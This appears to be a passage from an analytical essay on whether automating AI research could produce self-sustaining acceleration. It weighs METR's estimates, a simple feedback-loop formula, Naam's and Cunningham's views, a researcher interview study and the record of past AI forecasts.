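In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection that also applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic. To say that progress has doubled in speed, you need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and AI capability has no such scale. If an agent's horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, it gains 1, 2 and then 4 hours, which looks like acceleration, but its progress is steady if you count doublings. Both ways of counting are valid, but neither measures how much more useful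 the agent has become at research.

### How strong is the feedback?

The feedback loop that these companies are trying to measure is often called recursive self-improvement. Some people use the term for any help that AI gives to AI research, and others only for AI that builds its successors alone. Cunningham and eight co-authors therefore avoid it as a technical term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). They ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up because of the loop itself.

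Two of the co-authors summarize the paper in a note for METR. Their model breaks the loop into separate effects and combines them into a measure of its overall strength. They know least about how much a more capable AI model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they call their parameter estimates very loose.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies.

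A simple version of the loop shows what his figure means. Suppose that each unit of progress leads to *s* further units, which lead to *s*² more, and so on. If *s* is below 1, the total is

*1 + s + s² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − s)*

and if *s* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A loop that has to become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach 1 has an *s* of 0.1 to 0.2 today, so it adds between 11% and 25% to what people would achieve without it.

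In this simple version, *s* is also the share of current progress that comes from the loop, so METR's later results for Anthropic give a rough comparison. The table applies METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration to every row, although METR made that guess only for its main estimate.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Share of current progress due to the loop (*s*) | How many times stronger it would have to be |
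|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 0.07 | 14 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 0.52 | 1.9 |

Naam's range falls between the first two rows. METR's main estimate implies a much stronger feedback loop, though still well short of one that sustains itself. The comparison is crude because the threshold depends on how much the next improvement in AI would add, whereas METR estimated how much AI already adds.

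Naam's view that the available data make an explosion look unlikely soon does not flatly contradict the view of Cunningham's group that the data do not exclude one. They differ on how far today's data can be trusted as a guide to a later stage. Under the formula used for the 26% share, automating another ten percentage points of the work would raise the maximum speed-up from 1.35 to 1.56, while going from 80% to 90% would raise it from 5 to 10. The loop could therefore get several times stronger as automation approaches completion, without any change in how good AI research is at producing ideas. Whether acceleration would then last depends on *r*, the returns to research effort under full automation, and estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

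They also disagree about how much the growing difficulty of research matters. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain it. In that case, companies could automate a lot of research and see little acceleration. Part of his argument in September was that there were no signs of acceleration yet, which became harder to maintain after METR's assessment came out in November. But one year of faster progress on tests at one company is still consistent with his view that the gains will get harder to find.

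Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he doubts that an explosion should be at the centre of the safety debate. He thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not one happens.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the best coding or research systems for internal use,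 as Anthropic and OpenAI now do with some models.

Most participants expected AI to go from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next and when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading companies. People at those companies know more about the newest systems, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on those systems.

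These counts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14% of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. The team found seven participants through publications on topics such as self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who dismissed the idea also had little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

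Patel, who had objected to picturing a single AI that outthinks everyone, now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was most of a decade away. He thinks AI as good as the best human researchers is at most a couple of years away, citing METR's assessment and the rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. He still expects automated research to make a great deal of progress within a year, but not overnight.

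### What past forecasts can tell us

Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. Some forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey were about right on two of five tests and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, a hacking test, the best AI scored 82%, while the median forecast was 62%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions and found that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and experts were about equally accurate.

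Forecasters can repeatedly underestimate AI progress even when its growth rate is constant, so a record of low forecasts doesn't show that they are also underestimating the chance of an explosion. Suppose someone expects METR's time horizon to double every seven months, but it steadily doubles every 131 days. After a year and a half, they expect it to have grown sixfold, but it has grown eighteenfold, so their forecast is too low by a factor of three.

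Acceleration in a total can mislead in a similar way. The writer Benjamin Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even though neither company had to speed up.

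The underestimates are still a reason not to be very confident that an explosion won't happen. They would be evidence for an explosion only if forecasters raised their estimated growth rate after each miss and still found it too low, by more each time, even after accounting for the extra money and chips that companies were putting in.
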